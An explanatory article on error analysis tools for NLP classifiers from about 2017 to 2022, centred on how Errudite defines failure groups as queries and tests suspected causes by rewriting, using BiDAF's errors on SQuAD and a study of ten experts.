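# Error analysis tools for text classifiers before large language models

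## Failure groups and error analysis by hand

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a product review. Its developers usually summarize its quality by its accuracy, the fraction of test examples it labels correctly. Error analysis is the study of which inputs the classifier gets wrong and why. Between about 2017 and 2022, researchers in natural language processing built a series of error analysis tools to find groups of inputs on which a model failed systematically, such as sarcastic reviews or questions that begin with "why". Such groups are hardest to find when nobody suspects them beforehand. Developers who know about a group can decide what data to collect or what to warn users about, which they can't do from accuracy alone.

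### Tasks, datasets and models

Most of this work concerned sentiment classification, natural language inference and question answering.

In sentiment classification, the model decides whether a text is positive, negative or, in some datasets, neutral. *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification* (Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2019) lists sentences that all four of the paper's classifiers got wrong, including "Better at putting you to sleep than a sound machine." A human reader hears contempt in that sentence, although no single word is hostile. Several of the tools worked on customer reviews from Amazon and Yelp, with the customer's star rating as the label.

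In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (labelled "neutral"). The premise "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" entails "A man is making music", contradicts "The man is asleep" and leaves open "The man is famous". *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus SNLI, which has 570,000 such pairs. Crowd workers received an image caption as the premise and wrote hypotheses for the three labels. A later corpus, MultiNLI, was built in a similar way, but its premises came from nine sources of written and spoken American English (*Lost in Inference*, 2024).

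In extractive question answering, a model is given a question and a passage and must select the part of the passage that answers the question, called the answer span. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, collected 107,785 questions that crowd workers wrote about 536 Wikipedia articles. For example, one passage explains that precipitation falls under gravity, and the answer span for "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the single word "gravity". A model for this task is a classifier only in a loose sense, because its labels are the possible spans of the passage and so change with each passage. A passage of 100 words has 5,050 possible spans.

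Error analysts examined BiDAF more closely than any other SQuAD model. *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model, which makes two classifications over the words of the passage, one for the answer's first word and one for its last. It returns the span from word *k* to word *l*, with *k* ≤ *l*, that maximizes *p*<sub>start</sub>(*k*) × *p*<sub>end</sub>(*l*). On the SQuAD test set, a single BiDAF model scored 68.0% on exact match, which counts only spans that agree fully with a human answer, and 77.3% on F1, which gives partial credit for overlap.

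BERT, introduced in 2018, is trained in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to fill in words hidden in books and Wikipedia articles and to predict whether one sentence follows another. Developers then fine-tune it by continuing the training on labelled examples of one task. DistilBERT is a smaller, faster network trained to reproduce BERT's outputs. BERT was the most accurate of the four classifiers on all six sentiment datasets that Barnes and colleagues used, but it still made many errors. Its accuracy ranged from 84.2% on hotel reviews down to 53.0% on film reviews with five grades of sentiment.

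Some of the tools use a network's representations or loss as well as its answers. A representation is the vector of numbers a neural network uses to encode an input, usually taken from its last hidden layer. Loss is large when the model gives the labelled answer a low probability *p*, and is typically −log *p*. A probability of 0.9 on the correct label gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. BiDAF's loss adds one such term for the start of the answer and one for the end. Loss therefore distinguishes a confident mistake from a near miss, which a count of right and wrong answers cannot do.

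### Measuring a group

A slice is a set of examples that a stated rule or an algorithm picks out, whatever the model's error rate on it. A failure group is a slice whose members share a feature a person can state and on which the model errs clearly more often than average. For any slice, three fractions matter:

- error rate = errors in the slice ÷ examples in the slice
- error share = errors in the slice ÷ all the model's errors
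- support (or coverage) = examples in the slice ÷ all examples in the dataset

A slice's error share equals its support × (its error rate ÷ the error rate of the whole dataset), so a slice can hold a large share of the errors just because it is large. The counts below, invented for illustration, describe a sentiment classifier on 1,000 reviews.

| Slice | Examples | Errors | Error rate | Error share | Support |
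|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reviews | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Reviews over 100 words | 600 | 48 | 8% | 48% | 60% |
| Reviews that compare two products | 40 | 16 | 40% | 16% | 4% |

Comparisons are the failure group because the model errs on them four times as often as on average, even though they account for only 16 of the 100 errors. Almost half the errors are in long reviews, but the model does better on long reviews than on the rest. A developer who reads only the errors may well wrongly conclude that long reviews are the failure group.

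### Reading a sample of errors

Researchers usually drew a sample of errors, read them and sorted them into named causes. Seo and colleagues picked 50 questions at random from those that BiDAF had got wrong by exact match. They attributed 50% of the errors to imprecise answer boundaries, 28% to syntactic complications, 14% to paraphrase, 4% to a need for outside knowledge, 2% to a need to reason over several sentences and 2% to faulty preprocessing. In one boundary error, on a question about an EU regulation, the model returned "1 to 7" and the human answer was "articles 1 to 7". The two smallest categories contained one question each.

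In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) read 100 errors of a strong MultiNLI model in the same way. The most common cause was word overlap (29%), where the model tended to predict entailment when premise and hypothesis shared many words. Negation words such as "no" and "not", which pushed the model towards "contradiction", caused 13% of the errors, and missing real-world knowledge caused 12%. Antonyms caused 5%, as when the model took "Have her show it" to entail that the speaker had told her to hide it. They could find no cause for 26% of the errors.

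Barnes and colleagues read far more, starting with 1,113 sentences that all four of their classifiers had got wrong. They decided that the dataset's label was mistaken in 277 of them and kept the other 836. Most of their categories came from earlier work on sentiment, but a few, including mistaken labels, emerged only while they were reading. The method's real strength is that a person with no prior list can notice new kinds of problems, including errors in the data.

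Few researchers read errors on that scale. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) surveyed ten papers with manual error analyses, most of them about question answering. The samples ran from 50 to 200 errors, with a mean of 85.5, and half the papers used 55 or fewer. Often the sample covered less than 5% of the model's errors. BiDAF, with 68% exact match, gets about 3,400 of the 10,570 questions in SQuAD's development set wrong, so a sample of 50 covers about 1.5% of its errors.

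Small samples often miss rare causes. If one cause accounts for 1% of a model's errors, a random sample of *n* errors contains no instance of it with probability 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. The cause is therefore absent from about 61% of samples of 50 errors, 43% of samples of 85, and 13% of samples of 200. A researcher would have to read 299 errors to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. One instance rarely reveals a pattern, and a sample of 85 has only about a 5% chance of containing three or more. For BiDAF, 1% of the errors is about 34 questions, which would be enough to study if someone could group them.

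Even for causes that appear in the sample, the estimated shares are imprecise. If one error in a sample of 50 has a given cause, the 95% confidence interval for that cause's true share runs from 0.05% to about 11%. Sorting errors by cause is also subjective, and experts who tried to recreate the BiDAF categories defined them very differently.

### What a sample of errors leaves out

Reading more errors would fix the sampling problem but not a more basic one. Errors alone show what share of them involve a suspected cause, but not the error rate when that cause is present, because the correctly classified texts are left out. The suspected cause may be just as common in those texts.

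Rondeau and Hazen (2018), in *Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, checked for this. They took the answers of six SQuAD systems, which were BiDAF and two other models, each as a single network and as an ensemble. They called a question easy if all six systems matched a human answer exactly (5,874 questions, or 56%) and hard if no system got it even partly right (429, or 4%). They then read examples, mainly hard ones, and guessed at causes. For each guess, they wrote a program to compute a matching attribute of every example, such as its length or the presence of a word. They measured how well the attribute separated easy questions from all the others using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly drawn easy question ranks above a randomly drawn other question. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives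 1.0.

Reading difficulty did not explain the errors well, though it had seemed an obvious cause. The school grade level of the text scored 0.53, and a full set of readability measures scored 0.54. One of the easy questions, for example, came with a dense passage on commutative rings. Rondeau and Hazen warn that investigators tend to explain a model's errors by whatever they themselves found hard. The number of question words close to the correct answer scored 0.60, or 0.71 when combined with attributes such as whether the answer was a named entity (a person, a date, a place). That still leaves much unexplained, and Rondeau and Hazen trained and scored their classifiers on the same questions, which inflates the scores. The analysis took them three to four weeks.

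Negation in sentiment classification is a smaller example of why errors need to be compared with correct predictions. In 80% of the sentences that the classifiers of Barnes and colleagues got right, the "not" had no bearing on the word that carried the sentiment, against 25% of those they got wrong. Barnes and colleagues infer that the classifiers had learned to ignore most negations. The distance between the "not" and the word it negates, which might seem a likely cause of errors, differed little, averaging 2.7 words in the sentences the classifiers got wrong and 2.5 in those they got right.

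Even a proper comparison of rates doesn't show whether the feature causes the errors or merely accompanies them. Naik and colleagues tested some of their suspected causes by adding them to examples. When they appended "and true is true" to every hypothesis, which lowers the word overlap without changing the correct label, the accuracy of the model they had analysed by hand fell from 74.2% to 47.2%. With "and false is not true", which adds a negation, it fell to 39.5%. To test mismatched lengths, they added five copies of the first phrase to the end of the premise, and accuracy fell to 48.2%. Length mismatch thus lowered accuracy about as much as reduced word overlap did, although it had explained only 3% of the errors in the hand-sorted sample and word overlap had explained 29%. The appended phrases are odd English, so these drops don't measure how often ordinary text triggers the weakness.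 But they do suggest that a cause's share of a hand-sorted sample is a bad guide to how much it can lower accuracy.

### Three ways to form a group

The tools of this period worked on the whole dataset, including examples the classifier had labeled correctly. They differed in how groups were formed, and therefore in how much someone had to guess in advance.

The most direct way to form a group is for a person to define it, as a query or a short program, and let the computer collect every example that fits. Errudite works this way, and so do the subpopulations in *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021), such as film reviews of fewer than 50 words. The person needs a complete hypothesis about what causes errors before the tool groups anything, but the group then comes with its description. Goel and colleagues complain that existing tools helped people write tests but gave them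 little guidance on which test to run.

A program can instead search a fixed list of attributes for values, or combinations of values, with a high error rate. The person no longer has to guess that the classifier fails on short reviews containing the word "refund", but length and "refund" must both be on the list. Slice Finder, which Chung and colleagues presented in 2018, searches this way. Wu and colleagues object that predefined attributes suit structured data, where the features are explicit from the start, but are too rigid for free text. For example, the search cannot identify sarcasm as a source of errors unless someone has written a detector for it.

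Clustering requires the least guessing because nobody has to name a cause or list attributes first. A program groups examples whose vectors lie close together in the model's representation, often using the loss as a further signal, so that similar errors may end up together. Somebody still has to choose the layer and the number of clusters. This method comes closest to slice discovery in the full sense, the automatic search for failure groups without a predefined hypothesis about them. The program doesn't describe the groups, so a person has to read the examples and work out what they have in common, if anything. A group is coherent only if its members share one describable feature that most examples outside it lack, and two texts can lie close together in a network's representation without sharing anything a reader could name.

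## Errudite: defining groups as queries and testing causes by rewriting

Errudite is an interactive program for testing suspected causes of error. An analyst writes a suspected cause as a query, collects every example that matches, and then edits those examples to see whether the errors disappear. Wu and colleagues presented it in 2019 and demonstrated it mainly on BiDAF and the SQuAD development set. They wanted hypotheses exact enough that two people would collect the same examples. "The model is bad on long questions" doesn't define "long", so the analyst has to write something like "longer than 20 tokens", where a token is a word or a punctuation mark.

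### The query language

According to the *Overview* page of its documentation, Errudite annotates the dataset with spaCy, an open-source library for processing language, before users write any queries. Each token gets a part of speech, a lemma (the dictionary form, such as "create" for "created") and, if it belongs to a name, date or quantity, an entity type such as PERSON, DATE or CARDINAL (a plain number). Queries can refer to these labels as well as to the words themselves.

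Wu and colleagues explain the language with a question that BiDAF got wrong, "Who created the 2005 theme for Doctor Who?" According to the passage, John Debney created a new arrangement of Ron Grainer's original theme in 1996, and Murray Gold provided another when the series returned in 2005. The correct answer is "Murray Gold", but BiDAF returned "John Debney".

The lowest layer of the language consists of targets, the pieces of text that a query can refer to. They are the question `q`, the passage or context `c`, the correct answer `g` (for "ground truth") and the answer `p(m)` that a model `m` predicted. Two functions extract smaller targets from larger ones. `sentence(g)` is the whole sentence that contains the correct answer, and `token(c, pattern="PERSON")` is the list of tokens in the passage that belong to people's names.

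Attribute extractors compute a value from one or more targets. For the Doctor Who question, some of the values are:

| Extractor | What it computes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `length(q)` | Number of tokens in the question | 9 |
| `ENT(g)` | Entity type of the correct answer | PERSON |
| `f1(m)` | Word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one | 0 |
| `is_correct_sent(m)` | Whether the model's answer lies in the right sentence | False |
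| `overlap(q, sentence(g))` | Fraction of the question's tokens that recur in the sentence with the correct answer | 0.25 |

Other extractors return the question word, the distance in tokens between the predicted and the correct answer, or how often a word occurs in the training data.

Operators join these values into conditions. `ENT(g) != ""` is true when the correct answer has some entity type. `overlap(q, sentence(p(m))) > overlap(q, sentence(g))` is true when the sentence containing the model's answer has a larger share of the question's words than the sentence containing the correct answer. An analyst who suspects that BiDAF merely matches words can express that suspicion in one line, whereas Rondeau and Hazen had to program each attribute separately.

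Errudite's query language can only describe what its annotations cover. It has no extractor for sarcasm or paraphrase, so an analyst has to approximate them with measures such as word overlap. If the tagger misses a name in a question, every query about names omits that question without warning.

### The distractor hypothesis

In the Doctor Who error, BiDAF seems to have matched the "who" question to a person but picked the wrong one. This fits what Wu and colleagues call the distractor hypothesis, that the model is good at matching a question to an entity type but is distracted by other entities of that type in the passage. Four of the ten experts who tried Errudite came up with a version of this hypothesis on their own.

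The query for this hypothesis has five lines. Each line narrows the set left by the lines above it, and the last column gives BiDAF's exact-match accuracy on the set that remains.

| Line | Condition | In plain words | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | none | All questions | 68% |
| 1 | `ENT(g) != ""` | The correct answer is an entity | 80% |
| 2–3 | `count(token(c, pattern=ENT(g))) > count(token(g, pattern=ENT(g)))` | The passage has more tokens of that entity type than the correct answer does, so it may contain rivals | 79% |
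| 4 | `ENT(g) == ENT(p(m))` | The model's answer has the same entity type as the correct one | 88% |
| 5 | `f1(m) == 0` | The model's answer shares no words with the correct one | 0% |

All five conditions together select 192 questions, 5.7% of BiDAF's errors. These questions all appear to confirm the hypothesis because the query selects only those with an entity as the answer, a possible rival in the passage and a wrong prediction of the right type. Line 5 excludes every question that BiDAF answered correctly despite a rival in the passage.

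The earlier lines provide the missing comparison. If rival entities made questions hard, accuracy should fall when lines 2–3 restrict the set to passages that may contain them, but it only drops from 80% to 79%. Both figures are well above BiDAF's overall accuracy of 68%, so questions with rival entities aren't a failure group. The experts who had believed the hypothesis rejected or revised it after building similar groups.

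The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 79% group is part of the 80% group, so the two figures have to be close if most passages contain rivals. If 90% of the entity questions had a possible rival, for example, accuracy on the other 10% would be 89%, ten points higher than on the questions with rivals. If half of the questions had one, the gap would be only two points. Comparing questions that have rivals with questions that have none would be a cleaner test.

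Lines 2–3 also count tokens, so a passage that names Murray Gold twice has four PERSON tokens against the answer's two and passes the test even if it mentions nobody else. Some of the questions "with rivals" may therefore have none, which would bring the two accuracies closer together. Readers can at least spot this flaw by inspecting the definition, which they couldn't do with a hand-sorted category such as "distracted by a similar entity".

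The 88% is harder to interpret because line 4 filters on the model's own output. When BiDAF's answer is exactly right, it almost automatically has the same entity type as the correct answer. Line 4 therefore keeps the correct answers and removes only wrong ones, which raises any model's accuracy, however easily rivals distract it. Of every 100 questions that pass lines 2–3, BiDAF gets 79 right. If those 79 make up 88% of the questions left after line 4, about 90 questions remain, and BiDAF gets 11 of them wrong. So line 4 discards about 10 of the 21 errors, and the other 11, roughly half, are answers of the right type. Some of those 11 are boundary errors that overlap with the correct answer, which line 5 then excludes.

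Wu and colleagues read the 88% as a sign that BiDAF is quite accurate once it has matched the question to the right type. That fairly describes the model's answers, but comparing the 88% with the 68% or 80% doesn't show that rivals do little harm. An analyst can define the groups behind the first three accuracies without running the model, whereas membership in the 88% group depends on what the model answers.

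Errudite's interface shows the size and error rate of each saved group and draws histograms of any attribute, split into correct and incorrect predictions. Among all questions whose answer is an entity, the most common types were dates, people, organizations and plain numbers. People and plain numbers made up a larger share of the 192 errors than of all these questions, and organizations a smaller share. Wu and colleagues note that this difference is worth looking into. The general hypothesis failed, but a narrower one, that BiDAF confuses people and numbers in particular, could still hold.

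### Removing the suspected cause

Rivals may still have caused many of the 192 errors, even if they don't make questions harder on average. Errudite tests this by counterfactual rewriting, or editing an input to remove the suspected cause and running the model again. Analysts had long done this by hand for single examples. Errudite edits a whole group with a rule of the form `rewrite(target, from → to)`. For example, `rewrite(q, "who VERB" → "what person VERB")` changes "Who created" to "What person created" and does the same for any other verb.

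Errudite comes with some rewrite rules, written after interviews with question-answering experts. One deletes every sentence of the passage except the one with the correct answer, to test whether the other sentences cause the error. Another replaces pronouns with the names they refer to.

For the distractor hypothesis, Wu and colleagues replaced the model's wrong answer, wherever it stood in the passage, with the meaningless token "#". The Doctor Who passage now began with "# created a new arrangement". In a passage that put Warsaw "about 300 km (190 mi)" from the Carpathian Mountains, BiDAF had answered a question about kilometres with the figure in miles, and the rule turned "190" into "#". BiDAF then answered all 192 questions again:

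- In 91 cases (48%, as Wu and colleagues round it), the new answer was correct.
- In 56 cases (29%), the model gave a different wrong answer.
- In 45 cases (23%), it chose the same span as before, which now contained the "#".

The 91 corrected answers are the best evidence for the hypothesis. BiDAF found the right answer when only the rival was removed, so in that sense the error depended on the rival. The 56 new errors also support the hypothesis, because the new answer was almost always another entity of the same type. The rule removes only the rival that the model had picked, so others can remain, as Ron Grainer does in the Doctor Who passage after John Debney is removed. If those 56 cases count as distraction too, distraction accounts for about three quarters of the 192.

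Entity type can't explain why BiDAF chose the "#" in the other 45, because a "#" is neither a person nor a number. The words around it probably led BiDAF to choose it. Wu and colleagues say only that other factors seem to be involved.

They conclude overall that BiDAF is fairly accurate when rivals are present, but that rivals seem to confuse it when it does fail in this way. Both can be true because rivals can cause particular errors without raising the error rate.

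However, Wu and colleagues report no baseline for the 48%. If an edit spoils the span that BiDAF rated most likely, the model will often return its second choice, which may well be correct whatever caused the original mistake. The natural control would be to make the same edit to wrong answers whose entity type differs from that of the correct answer. If half of those errors also turned into correct answers, the shared type would not explain the corrections. The rewrite therefore shows that the correct answer was often BiDAF's second choice, but not why BiDAF preferred the wrong answer.

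Rewriting only errors creates a related problem. A wrong answer can only stay wrong or become right, so almost any change to the input will seem to help a little. Making the same kind of edit to correctly answered questions would show how many answers it breaks. Naik and colleagues had done the opposite and added suspected causes to examples. Adding a feature tests whether it is enough to produce errors, and removing it tests whether existing errors depend on it, so an analyst would do well to try both before calling the feature a cause.

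### Side effects of an edit

An edit always changes more than the suspected cause. A passage in which "#" created a new arrangement of a theme tune is unlike anything on Wikipedia, and that oddity may affect the network's answer. The rule searches for a string, so it can also alter the same name or number elsewhere in the passage, even in a sentence that helps answer the question. A few of the experts who tried the tool worried about such unintended effects.

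The most serious side effect is a change in the correct answer. The "#" rule is fairly safe from this, because line 5 of the query ensures that none of the deleted words appear in the correct answer. Most edits lack this protection. If a rule deletes "not" from a film review, the review's sentiment changes, and a classifier is right to change its label too. Someone has to relabel the edited examples or at least check a sample.

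*Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (2021) shows roughly how often automatic edits go wrong when they are much freer than search-and-replace. A program generated new combinations of question, passage and answer, and the researchers checked 300 by hand. They found 29.8% incorrect, or 25.3% after an automatic filter removed suspect ones. Errudite's rules change far less text, so their failure rate may be much lower. But if a quarter of a rewritten group had wrong labels, a model could seem to fail on those examples when its answers were right.

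Hand-written rules also cover only the edits that their writers think of. *Interactive AI Model Debugging and Correction* (Wu, 2022), a dissertation by Errudite's lead author, gives the example of someone testing how negation affects sentiment. They will probably turn "It is great for kids" into "It is not great for kids" but overlook "It could have been great for kids", which is just as negative. Polyjuice, published by Wu and colleagues in 2021, uses a language model to propose such variants. Testing an NLI model with Polyjuice showed that replacing a determiner such as "the" or "some" with "no" flipped 92.8% of the "neutral" predictions to "contradiction". Some of those flips may be right, since "no" changes what the sentence claims, so the percentage doesn't measure how often the model was wrong.

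### Errors from badly split text

In a smaller example, a rewrite showed that an explanation accounted for less than it first seemed to. Wu and colleagues sorted BiDAF's answers by F1 and noticed its answer to the question "John Mayow died in what year?" The passage gives his dates as "(1641-1679)". The tokenizer had treated "1641-1679" as a single token, so BiDAF couldn't select "1679" by itself. Its answer contained the right year but scored zero, because F1 compares whole tokens.

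To find similar cases, Wu and colleagues wrote the query `STRING(g) in STRING(p(m)) and f1(m) == 0`, which matches predicted answers that contain the correct answer as a run of characters but share no token with it. The query returned 26 questions, 0.8% of BiDAF's errors. Seo and colleagues' hand-sorted sample had contained only one such preprocessing error. Because the query described a symptom, it also caught errors whose cause Wu and colleagues hadn't expected, which made up some of the 26. In one passage, the year 1987 was followed by a comma and the tag "[citation needed]" with no space between them.

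They then wrote a rule that put spaces around each dash in the sentence with the correct answer. The rule applied to only 13 of the 26 questions, since the "citation needed" cases have no dash to separate. Wu and colleagues grouped the results by using Errudite to query the rewritten versions. After the rewrite, BiDAF answered 4 of the 13 questions correctly, gave the same answer as before with spaces added in 5, and chose a different wrong span in the remaining 4.

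So the bad split fully explained only 4 of the 13 errors. In the 5 unchanged cases, BiDAF could have chosen one year but still returned both, so it hadn't identified which one the question asked for. Its answer would now earn partial credit, but only because "1679" has become a token that the scoring can match. Someone sorting errors by hand could reasonably have blamed preprocessing for all 13, but repairing the tokenizer would not have fully corrected 9 of them. These proportions are rough because there are only 13 examples.

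### Suggestions from a highlighted word

In every example so far, somebody had an idea before writing a query. The part of Errudite that required the least guessing was its query suggestions. The analyst highlights a piece of text in an example, and the tool proposes queries that the example satisfies. Highlighting "John" in BiDAF's answer "John Debney" produces three kinds of suggestion:

- patterns for the highlighted words, such as answers that begin with a proper noun (tagged "NNP") or with a person's name ("PERSON")
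- comparisons between the model's answer and the correct one, for instance whether they have the same type or whether the model found the right sentence
- general attributes that experts often use, such as question type and length

The list contains at least one suggestion of each kind, always in that order. The tool produces the patterns by combining the highlighted words with their labels in every possible way. For example, "How many brownish" gives patterns such as "how many brownish", "how many ADJ" (any adjective) and "ADV ADJ ADJ".

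Within each kind, the tool ranks the candidates by a score:

score = error rate of the group ÷ |coverage − 50%|

The score divides a group's error rate by the distance of its coverage from 50%. Wu and colleagues chose this denominator to lower the scores of patterns that match only a handful of examples or nearly all of them. Answers that begin with "NNP" had an error rate of 27.1% and a coverage of 35.7%, so their score is 27.1 ÷ 14.3 = 1.90. For "how many ADJ", the figures were 62.9% and 0.6%, so the score is 62.9 ÷ 49.4 = 1.27. The second pattern's error rate is more than twice as high, but its score is a third lower because it matches so few examples. The two patterns were not ranked together, since the second comes from a different dataset, in which models answer questions about images.

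The last three rows of this table are invented cases that make the problem plainer.

| Group | Error rate | Coverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that begin with "NNP" | 27.1% | 35.7% | 1.90 |
| Answers that begin with "PERSON" | 22.1% | 10.3% | 0.56 |
| Questions that begin with "how many ADJ" | 62.9% | 0.6% | 1.27 |
| Invented: a rare group, always wrong | 100% | 1% | 2.04 |
| Invented: a large group, average for BiDAF | 32% | 40% | 3.20 |
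| Invented: a larger group, rarely wrong | 5% | 49% | 5.00 |

For a very rare group, the denominator is close to one half, so the score is about twice the error rate and can hardly exceed 2. As a group's coverage approaches 50%, the denominator approaches zero and the score grows without limit, even if the error rate is low. At 49.9% coverage, a group with 5% errors scores 50, and at exactly 50% the formula divides by zero. A group that makes up 1% of the data ranks below an ordinary group that covers 40%, even if the classifier gets every example in the smaller group wrong.

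The score also doesn't account for the model's average error rate. BiDAF gets 32% of all questions wrong by exact match. If the 27.1% error rate for answers that begin with a proper noun is measured the same way, BiDAF did better than usual on that group. The group would then not meet the definition of a failure group, even though its pattern scored highest of those reported for "John".

The bias towards large groups does less harm when all the candidates are small. Wu and colleagues compared a model that answers questions about images with an extension of it meant to count better. On a question that began "How many brownish", the extended model's answer was further off than the original's. They suspected that the word after "how many" mattered, so they highlighted the phrase and took Errudite's first suggestion, "how many ADJ". The extension had raised accuracy from 38% to 49% on questions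 with a noun after "how many", but the gain was only 3% on those with an adjective. The adjective group is 0.6% of 21,512 questions, or about 130, and a hand-read sample could easily have contained none of them. The group's 62.9% error rate is hardly above the original model's 62% on the noun questions, so the finding is that the extension barely helped with adjectives. Reaching it depended on someone highlighting the right words because they already suspected them.

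Errudite derives rewrite rules from a demonstration in much the same way. When an analyst changes "Who" to "What person" in one question, the tool finds the shortest stretch of text that accounts for the change and generalizes it with neighbouring words and labels. It tries each candidate rule on 100 random examples and offers the best five. Rules score higher if they apply widely without repeating one another, and lower if they are very abstract, such as replacing any noun with "What person". The edited text doesn't have to keep its meaning, since an analyst may want to change it, and the tool leaves any check for side effects to the analyst.

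### Where prior guesses remained

Even with suggestions, an analyst had to start from an example and decide which words in it mattered. *iSEA* (2022), which introduced a later error analysis tool, objects that Errudite's users must learn a new query language and already know enough about the model to ask relevant questions. The suggestions address the first objection more than the second. A user can pick up the syntax by clicking, but clicking "John" returns patterns about names and nothing about weaknesses unrelated to the highlighted text.

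Errudite's graphical interface, which provides the suggestions, supports only question answering on text and on images, and the code page says its developers don't expect to extend it. For other tasks, the page recommends a version for programming notebooks, which has the query language and the rewriting but not the suggestions. Someone studying a sentiment or NLI model would have had to write code to load the dataset and wrap the model, and then think of every query unaided. Wu mentions people who applied the tool to new problems, including researchers in relation extraction, the task of identifying how two entities in a text are connected, and a question-answering team at Apple.

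The same dissertation concedes that hand-written filters depend heavily on the user's expertise and can produce unrepresentative groups. Tempura, which Wu and colleagues at Apple published in 2020, removes the need for hand-written queries on datasets of short questions. It replaces each word of every question with its lemma, entity type or part of speech, in all combinations. "How rich is Bill Gates" yields templates such as "how rich is PERSON" and "how ADJ is Bill Gates", and each template defines a slice. The tool displays a representative selection of templates with their coverage and error rates, and the analyst can move from one to a broader or narrower one. The analyst can therefore see how the model does on "how rich" questions without first suspecting a problem there. The method relies on questions being short and similar in structure. It can't group two texts that share a meaning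 but no grammatical pattern, and a long review has too many words for one template to describe it all.

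## What ten experts found with Errudite

Wu and colleagues recruited four graduate students and six researchers or engineers from industry to try Errudite. Each had built between one and six question-answering models, with an average of 3.1. They spent 90 minutes analysing BiDAF's answers on SQuAD. After a tour of the tool, which used the badly split "1641-1679" as its example, they tried to rebuild some of the error categories from the hand-sorted sample in the original BiDAF paper, then explored the model's errors freely. They rated their results on five-point scales, where 5 was the most favourable.

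Nobody did the same tasks without Errudite, so the study can't show that the tool works better than reading errors or writing one's own scripts. Wu and colleagues describe their approach as mainly qualitative, aimed at learning how Errudite shaped people's experience of error analysis. The replication task still gave objective results, because every query selects a definite set of errors.

### Rebuilding the published categories

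The participants read the error analysis by Seo and colleagues, which gives each category a short name, a percentage and one example. They then judged two queries that Wu and colleagues had written, for preprocessing mistakes and paraphrase problems, and wrote their own queries for imprecise answer boundaries and questions that need several sentences. They rated how closely each query matched the published category.

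| Category | Query written by | Error share in the 2016 sample | Error share of participants' groups | Confidence in the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Wu and colleagues | 2% | – | 4.3 |
| Paraphrase | Wu and colleagues | 14% | – | 3.1 |
| Imprecise boundaries | Each participant | 50% | 13.8% to 45.2%, mean 30.9% | 4.8 |
| Several sentences | Each participant | 2% | Mean 13.5% | 2.8 |

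The boundary category looked easy, and the participants were surest that they had reproduced it. Their ten whole-number confidence ratings had a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.60, so they must have been nine 5s and one 3. Yet the experts' boundary groups ranged from about 470 to about 1,530 of BiDAF's roughly 3,400 errors. At least 1,060 errors therefore counted as boundary errors for one expert and not for another.

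The participants' groups also differed in size from the original categories. Seo and colleagues had put 25 of their 50 errors in the boundary category, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 64% for its true share. The participants' mean was below that range, at 30.9%. Seo and colleagues had put one error in the multi-sentence category, which gives an upper limit of about 11%, and the participants' mean was above that, at 13.5%. Part of the second difference may come from the method, since Seo and colleagues put each error in only one category, whereas an error can match any number of queries. But overlap can only make groups larger, so it doesn't explain why the boundary groups were smaller. Wu and colleagues also used a different implementation of BiDAF, which may have made somewhat different errors.

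### Two definitions of an imprecise boundary

One participant counted an answer as a boundary error if its start and end were each within two tokens of the correct answer's, which covered 22.1% of BiDAF's errors. Another counted any answer that wasn't an exact match but had an F1 above 0.7, which covered 13.8%. In the table below, the first row is Seo and colleagues' example, the third follows a case that Wu and colleagues show, and the other two are invented.

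| Correct answer | Model's answer | F1 | Ends within two tokens? | F1 above 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "articles 1 to 7" | "1 to 7" | 0.86 | Yes | Yes |
| "gravity" | "under gravity" | 0.67 | Yes | No |
| "polynomial time hierarchy" | "polynomial hierarchy", from another sentence | 0.80 | No | Yes |
| A phrase of 20 words | Its first 12 words | 0.75 | No | Yes |

Both definitions agree on the published example, so it can't be used to choose between them. They differ on short answers. If the correct answer is a single word, even one extra word lowers F1 to 0.67, so the F1 definition can never count the mistake as a boundary error. For long answers, the F1 definition counts more mistakes as boundary errors than the other definition does.

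In the third row, the two participants disagreed about what the category is for. The participant who used F1 had noticed such cases and kept them because he decided that only the returned text mattered. The participant who counted tokens had refined his query specifically to exclude them. Either choice is defensible, but they lead to different repairs. Wadhwa, Chandu and Nyberg, in *Comparative Analysis of Neural QA models on SQuAD* (2018), also found many boundary errors in BiDAF and suggested post-processing the answer or improving the output layer, which picks the answer's first and last words. These changes might well trim "under gravity" to "gravity", but they are a less obvious remedy for an answer taken from the wrong sentence.

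With the queries, anyone can see that the two definitions of "imprecise boundaries" differ, and can run both on the same model. This is the study's best result, and it doesn't depend on the ratings. If two ordinary papers had reported this error at 22% and 14%, a reader would probably have concluded that the models differed.

### Disputes over paraphrase and multi-sentence errors

Participants disagreed about what "paraphrase" meant. Some took it to mean that the question and the sentence containing the answer have similar meanings but very different wording. Others took it to mean that the model's answer is a reworded version of the correct one. The first is a difficulty in the input, while the second may not be a mistake, since a reworded correct answer could still be right.

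Six of the ten disagreed with the published example. The question was "What is the first model of education, in the Australian system?" and, according to the passage, Australian education follows a "three-tier model" that includes primary, secondary and tertiary education. BiDAF answered "three-tier", and the correct answer was "primary education". The example fits neither reading well, because the question shares "model" and "education" with the passage, and "three-tier" doesn't mean "primary education". A reader could equally blame the question for using "model" instead of "tier". The participants who gave the query low ratings said that the category itself was too fuzzy to formalize. The category was nonetheless in common use. Wadhwa and colleagues had reported paraphrasing as the most frequent error category for DrQA, another SQuAD model.

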